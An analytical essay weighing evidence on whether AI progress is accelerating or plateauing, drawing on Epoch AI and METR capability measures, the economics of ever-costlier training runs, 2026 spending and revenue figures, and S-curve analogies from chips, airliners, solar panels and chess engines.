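Suppose model A scores 50% on an old test and model B scores 88%. On a newer test, B scores 12% and model C scores 50%. If α is 1 for both tests, B is two units above A, and C is two units above B. The index can therefore place C four units above A, even though A would score almost nothing on the new test and C almost 100% on the old one.

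Epoch AI looked for a change in pace by fitting one straight line to the ten record-setting models without reasoning training, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. It fitted another to the 13 record-setting reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The first line rises by 6 points a year and the second by 14. When o1-mini came out, the second line was almost 5 points above the first.

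The size and date of the acceleration depend on the method. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found a 90% acceleration and dated it to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, dated to October 2024.

Agreement between the two measures may be weaker evidence than it looks. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares the index to IQ, where statistical assumptions determine the distance between scores, so a rise from 115 to 130 need not be the same improvement as one from 85 to 100. The post adds that benchmarks depend partly on the models they test, so a shared artifact could explain the acceleration in both measures. Epoch AI also cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

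The index can't show whether progress has slowed over a few months, either. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in April 2026, and by mid-August the best public score had risen by only 0.8 points, when the trend implied a gain of more than 4. This shortfall doesn't establish a plateau, because each score is uncertain by about 3 points either way and the record was still inside the trend's 90% prediction range of 161.2 to 169.9.

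### One speed-up per company, or a continuing one

If nostalgebraist is right that OpenAI sped up once, in 2024, and Anthropic once, in late 2025, combining the two companies' data can make two separate speedups look like continuing acceleration.

Epoch AI's public scores roughly fit that account. OpenAI gained about 2 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, 17 from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and 12 from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Anthropic gained 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 22 from Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5. These rates depend on which models are compared. If the last period ends with Claude Opus 5, six weeks after Fable 5, Anthropic's 22 falls to 18. OpenAI's 12 becomes 21 if we compare GPT-5 Pro with GPT-5.5 Pro. Anthropic's speed-up appears with either endpoint, but OpenAI's recent pace could be slower or faster than in the previous period.

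METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed outside study of this question. Its staff spent 11 weeks at the company, reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's scores on its version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

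Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR gave two possible reasons for the difference. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would mean the acceleration is smaller than it seems. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, in which case Anthropic's own scores may be a better guide to its progress.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but thought that factors other than AI had probably mattered more in late 2025. That is compatible with nostalgebraist's account of how the acceleration began. The remaining disagreement is about whether AI assistance now sustains it and will increase it.

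Forecasters have relied heavily on the estimate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer that AI progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027, whereas in August the most bullish of them gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The lower end of METR's range would support a much smaller change.

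Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its internal capability index had risen steadily, with no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code. But in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The contrast with Anthropic may be real or may come from the two companies' different indices. Either way, a speed-up at one company does not establish one across the industry.

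### What time horizons can still measure

METR measures the length of most tasks by timing skilled people and taking the geometric mean of their successful times. It then fits an S-shaped curve that relates a model's success rate to the logarithm of human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. This method assumes that doubling the human time always adds the same amount of difficulty.

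Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. Modeling difficulty with a flexible curve predicted held-out results better than using a straight line on all 12 of their measures. Difficulty was nearly constant for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes and rose fairly evenly elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

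GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes and GPT-4.5's was about 30, so most of the growth between them fell in the flat region. METR's chart may therefore have hidden a period of slow progress in 2023 and 2024. Horizons could also stall while models keep improving, if difficulty rises unusually steeply for tasks longer than the current limit of about 30 hours.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes, and after rescaling, these estimates almost matched the straight-line horizons. So METR's chart may track ability well even where its unit, human time, is misleading.

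At its 50% horizon, a model also tends to succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Across all models, Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. If runs were independent, the straight-line fit would predict about 60%.

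*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that a time-horizon curve can't show how an agent's risk of failure changes as it works, whereas repeated runs of the same task can. Errors in how long people are recorded as taking to complete the tasks can also bias the result. For 29% of METR's tasks, an expert estimated this time because there were no usable measurements.

The largest problem is that METR is running out of hard tasks. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledged that its updated suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 then got a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* puts the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months. Even at that pace, the more than 12-fold range of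 the interval covers a full year of progress, so it could hide a year-long plateau. Since May, METR has labeled measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Shorter horizons are uncertain too. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* considers Claude 3.5 Sonnet obviously more capable than GPT-4, but points out that METR's intervals for the two models overlap substantially.

According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic's August risk report said that its most concrete task-based evaluations had also begun to saturate, and the company became less confident that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Researchers keep building harder tests, but *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that models have been saturating them ever faster.

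In November, Kinniment and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks and warned that capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the latest models could finish tasks that take people about a work week, and that time horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months.

Models did much worse on tasks that required judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This could be a lasting weakness, because reinforcement learning is harder to apply when nobody can quickly check an answer. But a score of zero on designing evaluations is as uninformative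 as it was on ARC-AGI-3 in March.

### Models that companies keep unreleased

Public charts leave out models that companies have not released. If the delay between finishing a model and releasing it stays the same, the public curve is late but has the right slope. If the delay grows from three months to six over a year, the public sees only nine months of progress in that year, and the pace looks a quarter slower than it is.

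Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate of Anthropic's pace from about 1.7 times its earlier pace to 1.9. With public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule that out. They do weaken the argument, but METR did not have unrestricted access to them, and outsiders can't test them.

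Companies can also hide disappointing results. Anthropic never released Claude 3.5 Opus, so the model has no score on any public chart. If companies shelve their weakest large models, the public record makes scaling look more reliable than it was.

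## Economic limits and technical limits

A company that shelves a large model, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.5 Opus, may have reached a technical limit or an economic one. At a technical limit, no amount of money would buy further improvement with the methods available. At an economic limit, more spending would still improve the model, but the improvement would not repay its cost. A wall is a technical limit, while the cost claim is that developers have reached an economic one. An economic limit moves when prices or demand change, but a technical limit moves only when someone finds a new method.

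### On a power law, the economic limit comes first

An unbroken power law has no technical limit at any finite size, because ten times the compute always removes the same share of the reducible loss. It does have an economic limit. Suppose that one FLOP costs p dollars and that lowering the loss by one nat is worth v dollars. Under the formula L(C) = E + A·C^(−a), one more FLOP lowers the loss by a·A·C^(−a−1). Buying more compute stops paying at the amount K where the value of that reduction equals the price:

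v·a·A·K^(−a−1) = p

K = (v·a·A/p)^(1/(1+a))

The amount of compute worth buying, K, is finite whenever the value of each nat of loss reduction, v, is finite. A company should therefore stop buying compute even though more would still reduce the loss. With the Hoffmann exponent of 0.15, making each nat ten times as valuable raises K only 7.4-fold.

If the real curve has a wall at some finite size, the company reaches whichever limit, economic or technical, takes less compute to reach. Outsiders then learn nothing about where the other limit is.

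The assumption that every nat is worth the same is weak. Success at a task follows an S-shaped curve, so the value of a small drop in loss can vary greatly along the curve. A run with ten times the compute might therefore lose money while one with a hundred times the compute makes a large profit, because only the larger run gets the model past a valuable threshold. But somebody would have to pay for the larger run before anyone knew where the threshold was.

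### Steps that each cost ten times more

Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds the same step in capability, and successive runs cost $0.1 billion, $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion. (Each of OpenAI's large Orion runs reportedly cost about $0.5 billion.) A step is worth the extra profit the better model earns, after serving costs, before rivals catch up. The table starts from the $0.1 billion model and assumes the next step is worth $5 billion.

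| Cost of the next run | Result if every step is worth $5 billion | Result if the value triples each step | Result if the value grows tenfold each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | +$4 billion | +$4 billion | +$4 billion |
| $10 billion | −$5 billion | +$5 billion | +$40 billion |
| $100 billion | −$95 billion | −$55 billion | +$400 billion |

The technology works equally well in every row of the table. But unless each step is worth ten times as much as the last, the runs eventually cost more than they return. Faster growth in value only delays that point if it stays below tenfold. The real cost is higher than the table shows, because OpenAI used only about a tenth of its 2024 research compute for final runs.

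When costs fall, the value of each step doesn't have to grow as much. If a given result becomes h times cheaper between one run and the next, the value of a step needs to grow only 10/h-fold. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, by Roodman and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI, estimates that AI prices are falling six times as fast as compute prices. On a logarithmic scale, this implies that compute gets about 1.5 times cheaper each year. If methods also become four times as efficient each year, as *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* assumes, a given result gets six times cheaper a year.

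A company that waits 15 months can buy the next step for what the last one cost. If it waits nine months, it pays 2.6 times as much, and if it waits six, about four times as much. On these assumptions, the economic limit restricts the pace of the steps more than their number. But companies rarely feel free to wait, because a rival may take their customers in the meantime.

### Serving costs and the split between three uses

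The value of a scaling step depends partly on how much it costs to serve the model. A model four times as large is cheaper per answer only if it needs less than a quarter of the tokens. GPT-4.5, which cost developers 15 to 30 times as much as GPT-4o, shows how high serving costs can shrink the market for a better model. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes Meta describing a similar problem on its third-quarter earnings call. Meta called its Muse models "very compute-intensive to run" and expected to improve their cost efficiency more than tenfold within a year, which would make them profitable once their sources of revenue had grown.

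Andrew Lohn told Transformer that companies face a three-way trade-off between pretraining, post-training and inference. In principle, a company should move money among the three until the last dollar spent on each buys the same gain. The gains are hard to compare because a company pays for training once but pays for inference each time the model answers.

Suppose a company can get the same improvement either by spending another $1 billion on training or by letting the model reason longer, which adds two cents to the cost of each answer. Training is cheaper if the model will give more than 50 billion answers. If the extra training produces a larger model that costs one cent more per answer, the break-even point rises to 100 billion. A popular chatbot may pass that number, but a specialist tool for mathematicians probably won't, so the best choice depends on demand as well as the scaling laws.

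The three uses also affect one another. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* cites evidence from open models that reinforcement learning works much better on models with more pretraining compute. It also argues that reinforcement learning gets expensive when customers want help in many fields, because each field needs its own training, which can harm performance in others. A better base model improves performance in all of them. A company that compared the three uses only by their immediate gains would therefore spend too little on pretraining.

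### Spending, revenue and losses in 2026

Spending has not plateaued. The table shows four large technology companies' planned capital spending for 2026, which Fitzgerald compiled from their guidance to investors.

| Company | Plan in January 2026 | Plan in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
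| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

The October plans add up to $720–740 billion. Some of this pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year before. Microsoft had lowered its plan by $5 billion since July, but only because suppliers delivered capacity late.

The companies can no longer pay for all of this from current earnings. Their combined free cash flow (the cash left after capital spending) was $62 billion over the latest 12 months, down 70% from a year earlier. Alphabet's capital spending was 121% of its operating cash flow in the third quarter, and the company sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes, according to Rijo's *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026). Meta reported quarterly free cash flow of −$2.12 billion,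 according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026).

OpenAI's costs are still about twice its revenue. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports figures from third-quarter investor documents seen by The Wall Street Journal. Revenue was $10 billion, up almost 50% from the second quarter, and the adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. OpenAI lost $1.09 for each dollar of revenue, down from about $1.50 in the second quarter. The adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of stock-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), and it isn't the same as the cash the company used.

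Anthropic is much closer to breaking even. It had $16.96 billion in revenue and an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, according to its filing for a share offering. Dina notes that the two companies count sales through partners differently, so their revenues aren't quite comparable.

Anthropic went public on November 19. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that the company sold about $81 billion of shares and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the first day's closing price. The $81 billion would pay for about two years of compute at Anthropic's third-quarter rate of spending, or less than one year if that spending keeps growing fourfold a year. The money should last longer because revenue covers most of Anthropic's costs. The offering shows what investors expect the company to earn, which is not evidence of what its last training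 run earned.

Neither company's accounts show whether a particular training run paid for itself. A quarter's revenue comes from models trained earlier, while much of the spending goes toward later ones. Suppose each run earns twice its cost a year later, and runs cost $10 billion, $30 billion and $90 billion in successive years. The company loses $10 billion in the second year and $30 billion in the third, even though each earlier run made a profit. But if the $90 billion run then earns nothing, the company loses more than twice the $40 billion it made on the first two. An outsider who sees growing losses can't tell which of these situations the company is in.

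Growth rates are a little more informative. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was almost three times its level a year earlier, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute spending also grows threefold a year. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, while fourfold yearly growth in compute spending is equivalent to 41% a quarter. So far, demand has roughly kept up with the cost of compute at both companies. It may not continue to, since Anthropic's revenue growth was down from 144% the quarter before, and executives have an obvious interest in telling investors that demand will keep up.

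### Falling prices for old capability

Roodman and Bye tracked the lowest price of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it has fallen about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, one of OpenAI's reasoning models could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question.

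Progress at the frontier can still be expensive. These figures track the price of a score only after some model has reached it, so they leave out the cost of getting there, including training and failed experiments. If an answer of a certain quality costs $1 today, it will cost about 8 cents next year, but the next level of quality may cost $1, $10 or $100 when it first appears. The highest scores also tend to require more spending on each answer, as Ben Cottier of Epoch AI explains in the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*. Running the model for OpenAI's breakthrough score on the ARC-AGI puzzles reportedly cost $3,000, according to *The Price of Progress* (2025).

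Customers may not see much of the saving either. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) studied the posted prices of 3,208 models and found that, after adjustment for quality, prices fell by about half each year, far slower than Epoch AI's 13-fold. The two figures probably differ because Epoch AI followed the cheapest model at each score, while Zhu measured the whole market. The price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. These results are sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. When Zhu excluded those with signs of contamination, the yearly rate of change in the price index shifted by an amount equal to two thirds of the measured fall.

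Falling prices can make the next step harder to pay for. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall fastest, by about 66% a quarter, just after a model first reaches a given score. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium before competition removes it. If a company's price fell that fast and it sold the same number of answers each quarter, it would earn only about 1.5 times its first quarter's revenue over the model's life. To keep revenue level, it would have to sell about three times as many answers each quarter as in the one before. Most companies can probably lower their prices more slowly, because customers don't all switch to the cheapest model at once. Still, a developer has less time to earn back the cost of a $10 billion training run when rivals soon offer the same quality for a fraction of the price.

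### What a funding collapse would look like

If investors stopped paying for larger runs, benchmark scores and losses would flatten over time, as they would at a technical wall. Epoch AI's report *AI in 2030* calls scaling up compute "the key to AI progress", and if that is right, a funding cut would directly slow progress. Readers could not distinguish the two causes using the loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published, because those curves plot loss against date. On a scaling-law plot of loss against compute, a technical wall would flatten the curve, while a funding collapse would only leave it without points for larger runs. Without such a plot, investors might mistake a plateau caused by lack of funding for a technical wall and withdraw more money, which would prolong the plateau.

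Such a collapse is plausible. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) says that OpenAI reported annualized revenue of about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before. The shortfall added to talk of a bubble, although OpenAI was still raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026).

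The usual reply is that more efficient methods would still arrive, and the earlier assumptions allow a rough estimate of how much they would help. If training compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve fourfold, a step equivalent to ten times the compute takes about nine months. If companies froze their budgets, cheaper compute and better methods would still provide a step every 15 months. Progress would be about 40% slower, but it would continue.

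A severe collapse in budgets would be harder to tell from a technical limit. If budgets fell by nine tenths, the best run a company could afford would produce a model one step worse than the one it already had. Catching up with its old model would take about 15 months, and a chart of the best base models would be flat until then. Better post-training might still raise capability scores in the meantime. But methods would probably improve more slowly too, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. If methods improved only twofold a year, catching up would take about 25 months. The reply is right that the plateau would end, but it would last long enough for many people to declare that scaling was over.

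Two things would soften a fall in AI spending. Developers could go on renting the existing chips, perhaps at lower prices, since Alphabet told investors that its servers generally have useful lives of six years. Large companies have also made commitments years ahead. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments that stretch past 2031. Even if Alphabet decided tomorrow to cut back on AI, its spending would take years to fall.

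Prices would be a poor guide to what had happened. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr noted that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors have paid for part of the fall in prices. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* adds that competition stops lowering prices once they reach the competitive level, while technical progress could continue for longer. After a collapse, companies might raise prices to survive, so AI could become more expensive for customers even as the methods behind it kept getting cheaper.

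## S-curves and the history of other technologies

Running out of money is only one way for a technology to stop improving. A more general argument, which needs no details about AI, goes like this:

1. Technologies improve along S-curves. Progress is slow at first, then fast, then slow again near the technology's limit.
2. AI scaling is a technology.
3. Therefore AI scaling will level off, perhaps soon.

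Scaling will almost certainly level off eventually, because chips, electricity and money are finite and training compute can't grow fivefold a year forever. But this doesn't establish when, so the claim that scaling may level off soon needs separate evidence.

### Why early data can't locate the ceiling

The standard S-curve is the logistic curve, which grows according to this rule:

dy/dt = r·y·(1 − y/K)

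Here y is the level reached so far, r is the growth rate and K is the ceiling. While y is tiny compared with K, the bracket is almost 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As y approaches K, the bracket shrinks toward zero and growth stops. Starting from y₀, the level after t years is:

y(t) = K / (1 + (K/y₀ − 1)·e^(−r·t))

Suppose two curves start at 1 and grow at a rate of 0.7 a year, so they double about once a year at first. One has a ceiling of 100 and the other 1,000.

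| Curve | Year 3 | Year 6 | Year 9 | Year 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 100 | 7.6 | 40 | 85 | 98 |
| Ceiling of 1,000 | 8.1 | 63 | 353 | 817 |
| No ceiling | 8.2 | 67 | 545 | 4,447 |

After three years the two S-curves differ by only 6%, although one ceiling is ten times the other. A slight error in the growth rate would hide that difference, because a curve with the higher ceiling and a growth rate of 0.68 would also have reached 7.6, the same as the lower curve. The gap is obvious by year six, but by then the lower curve is only about seven months from its midpoint, or inflection point, where growth starts to slow.

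Real technologies may be even harder to forecast, because they might not slow down as smoothly as the formula assumes. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes curves that grow exponentially until they reach half their ceiling. Even perfect measurements up to that point contain no information about where the ceiling is.

The errors also tend to go in one direction. *Forecasting* (2020) warns that curve-fitting programs make an S-curve flatten as early and as low as they can, and advises forecasters to prefer the fit with the highest ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues found that the estimated inflection point tends to fall close to the date of the forecast. In one of their examples, the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and later forecasters kept announcing an imminent peak while production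 continued to rise.

### A dated forecast for AI

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025, and found that the inflection point had already passed, on June 6, 2025. Their curve missed the measured horizons by about 5 minutes on average, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential curve.

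That comparison favors the S-curve because the program that fitted it minimized squared errors measured in minutes, so the few recent models with horizons of an hour or more almost entirely determine the fit. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which gives every doubling equal weight. METR also rejects logistic fits at this stage because small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings.

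A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point. METR measured a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, which was released two months after the supposed inflection, so the fitted ceiling can't have been much above four and a half hours. Eleven days after the date on the paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart with a horizon of about 12 hours, and even the lower end of the confidence interval was 5.3 hours. METR had changed its task suite in the meantime, but that probably explains only a small part of the gap. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* lists this forecast first among misidentified S-curves, ahead of repeated official forecasts that the growth of solar power would level off.

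Ge and colleagues said they wanted only to show how fragile the exponential forecast was, not to make a rigorous one of their own. They also proposed a model in which capability is the product of two S-curves, one for base models and one for reasoning. The base curve passed its midpoint in November 2024, and the reasoning curve was due to pass its own in June 2026. This model matched METR's exponential until about July 2026, after which capability would level off unless another breakthrough arrived. Capability had not leveled off by November, when time horizons were still doubling every few months. But there are good precedents for several S-curves together looking like an exponential.

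### How S-curves add up to steady growth

Moore's law, the long exponential rise in the number of transistors on a chip, may be a series of S-curves. Burg, Ausubel and Al-Ameri (2021), in *Moore’s Law revisited through Intel chip density*, measured transistors per square millimeter on leading Fairchild and Intel chips from 1959 to 2013 and found six S-curves. In each, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly grew for at least three years.

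Tenfold growth every nine years means doubling every 33 months, which the researchers also got when they fitted a plain exponential to the data from 1973 onward. The waits between bursts of growth matter as much as the bursts. If each new method had taken nine years longer to arrive, density would have doubled only every 65 months.

Steady growth therefore requires a new method to be ready around the time gains from the old one slow, and work on it usually has to start long before then. Deep-ultraviolet lithography, which may have driven the last of the six waves, was demonstrated in 1982 but did not enter production until the 1990s.

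The six curves together have 18 adjustable numbers, and Burg's team used only the densest chip of each year, so some of the waves may reflect Intel's product schedule. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) looked more broadly, comparing forecasting models on 25 technologies in six markets. A model in which performance improves in irregular steps, with waits between them, predicted better than smooth S-curves or Moore's law. This weakens the first premise of the argument as people usually picture it, because if technologies often pause and then jump, a flat year or two is weak evidence that one is near its limit.

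AI has made one successful transition of this kind, from pretraining to reasoning models in 2024. Researchers had known since 2022 that models do better when they write out their steps, which is the idea behind reasoning models. A second transition isn't guaranteed, and nobody can yet name the method that would follow reinforcement learning.

### Airliners, processors, solar panels and chess engines

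Airliners stopped getting faster about 60 years ago. The Boeing 707 cruised at 525 knots, and today's airliners cruise at about 480 to 510, according to MIT School of Engineering's *Why hasn’t commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* Mark Drela, an aeronautics professor, says the main reason is fuel economy. Faster flight was technically possible, since Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. MiGFlug's *Mach 2 to Mach 0.85* (2026) attributes the return to slower flight to fuel costs, noise rules and bans on sonic booms over land. Airliners kept improving in other ways. A Boeing 747 could provide 3.5 times as many passenger-kilometers a year as a 707, according to Transport Geography.

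Like Concorde, GPT-4.5 was better in some respects, but its running costs were too high to keep it in service. Demand may differ, though, because a faster airliner saves each passenger a few hours, while a more capable model can do work that earlier models couldn't do at any price.

Processor clock speeds stopped rising quickly because of heat. Intel's chips went from 5 megahertz in 1978 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, a 760-fold increase, but the fastest desktop chips now reach only about 6 gigahertz. Smaller transistors had been able to run at lower voltages, which limited the heat. Once voltages could not fall much further, faster chips became too hot to cool. Transistor counts kept rising, from about 125 million on Intel's 2004 chip to 80 billion on Nvidia's H100. Designers used the extra transistors to do many calculations at once, so the H100 is far more powerful than the 2004 chip even though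 it runs at only about 2 gigahertz.

AI's move from pretraining to reinforcement learning was similar to computing's move to parallel chips, and both work better for some tasks than others. Parallel chips help only with work that programmers can divide up, and reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

Solar panels show how long steady improvement can last despite diminishing returns. They cost around $100 per watt in the mid-1970s, adjusted for inflation, and now cost well under $1. The price has fallen by roughly a fifth each time the total number of panels made has doubled. This is a power law, like a scaling law for loss, and each further cut of that size requires as many new panels as the world has made so far. The price kept falling because sales grew as panels got cheaper, which paid for the next doubling, and because governments subsidized the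 early panels. Solar is a better analogy for the falling price of existing AI capability than for progress at the frontier, where a developer has to pay for a training run before it has anything to sell.

Chess engines are the closest match to AI scaling, because their developers also turned computing power into skill. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, studied engines from 1957 to 2019. Ten times the computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points on the Elo scale, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the points. Computing power grew by 38% a year, which accounts for about 34 of the 37.6 Elo points that engines gained each year. They also found that weather prediction, protein folding and other fields needed exponential growth in computing power to make linear gains, and warned that such progress would become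 too expensive as Moore's law broke down.

Chess programs improved at a very steady rate. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found only one notable jump in the best program's rating between 1984 and 2018, equal to four years of progress at the usual rate. The slump in AI funding that began in the late 1980s had no obvious effect on this trend.

Chess also has a real ceiling, which is perfect play. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), the computer scientist Ed Felten estimated that ceiling from the game itself rather than from the shape of the curve. An engine that makes no mistakes in half its games must score at least 25% against a perfect opponent, so its Elo rating is within about 200 points of a perfect player's. Research on engines' error rates suggested a ceiling of about 3600, when the best engine was rated about 3500. Felten predicted that progress would probably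 level off within a few years.

Progress in computer chess slowed but didn't stop. On the Computer Chess Index (2026), a rating list, the engine Stockfish gained about 51 points a year at the slowest time setting between February 2018 and September 2020, and about 25 a year from then to January 2026. Its next version gained up to 44 more, according to Stockfish's developers. Extra thinking time now helps less, as we would expect near perfect play. The slowest setting added 204 points over the fastest in 2020, but only 112 in 2026.

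Individual AI benchmarks have a ceiling like this, but nobody knows of one for general ability. A ceiling also does not have to be near human level. Chess engines leveled off only after they had become far too strong for people to compete with. By 2021 the best engine was already rated 665 points above the highest rating any human player had reached.

### Choosing the comparison

With cases this varied, analysts can pick one that suits their conclusion, such as airliners for a skeptic or solar panels for a proponent. They can also choose which quantity to track within a case, since airliner speed stalled while capacity grew, and clock speeds stalled while transistor counts grew. Felten adds that changing the scale can turn a linear trend into an exponential one, or the reverse.

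Comparing the causes of past slowdowns is more reliable than comparing the shapes of their curves. Processor clock speeds stalled because of heat, airliner speeds stalled because flying faster cost too much, and chess ratings slowed because little was left to improve. AI has no known equivalent of perfect play in chess, and each step in scaling costs about ten times as much as the last, so cost seems the most likely of these three limits to end AI scaling. When that happens depends on how much customers will pay, which we can't predict from these histories.

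Astral Codex Ten proposes a rule of thumb called Lindy's Law as a default for people who don't trust any model of what causes a trend. The rule is that a trend of unknown origin should last about as long again as it already has. If it has lasted t years, the chance that it ends within the next s years is s/(t + s). Scaling has lasted seven years, so the chance that it ends within two more is 22%. That counts against confidence that scaling will end soon, but it isn't negligible. The result also depends on when we start counting. If we start from the first reasoning models, a little over two years ago, the chance is 47%.

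### A technology that speeds up its own research

Another objection is that none of these technologies did its own research, whereas AI already seems to be speeding up AI research. If so, forecasts based on the older technologies may badly underestimate how fast successors will arrive.

The objection is strong, though there are partial precedents for a technology that helps improve itself and still meets limits. Engineers have long used computers to design the next generation of chips, and Moore's law still slowed as the work got harder. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, but perfect play was the upper limit on how much it could improve.

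Faster research also doesn't remove a ceiling. In the logistic example, doubling the growth rate brings the midpoint of the lower curve forward from 6.6 years to 3.3 but leaves its ceiling at 100. AI would make a bigger difference by finding successor methods sooner. If chip designers had never had to wait for the next method, tenfold gains in density would have taken six years instead of nine. But the compute needed for experiments could still limit how quickly AI finds new methods.

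If self-accelerating research does make AI unlike every earlier technology, skeptics can't use the history of those technologies as evidence for an early plateau, nor can proponents use Moore's law and solar panels as evidence for continued growth.

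## The skeptics' and the proponents' arguments, and how far to trust the speakers

It is unclear from history when scaling will level off, so skeptics and proponents argue mainly from how current models work. They agree on more than their slogans suggest. Nearly everyone accepts that models have kept improving since 2024 and that much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. They disagree about whether reinforcement learning is a continuation of scaling or a replacement for it.

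### The skeptical case

Gary Marcus set out the best-known version in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022):

1. Scaling has improved the prediction of words, which is not the same as comprehension.
2. Scaling laws are observations rather than laws of nature, so they may stop holding.
3. Models larger than GPT-3 already show faltering gains in truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.
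4. Trustworthy AI will therefore need more than deep learning, very likely including symbols that a program manipulates by explicit rules.

The first two steps are sound, but they show only that scaling could fail. The third was the evidence that it was failing, and that evidence has not held up well. GPT-4 came out a year later and nearly doubled GPT-3's score on MMLU. Marcus based the fourth partly on a 2021 contest in NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon every time, so players can't memorize it. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entries by a factor of three. The result showed a real weakness of deep learning in 2021, but one contest couldn't show that the weakness would last.

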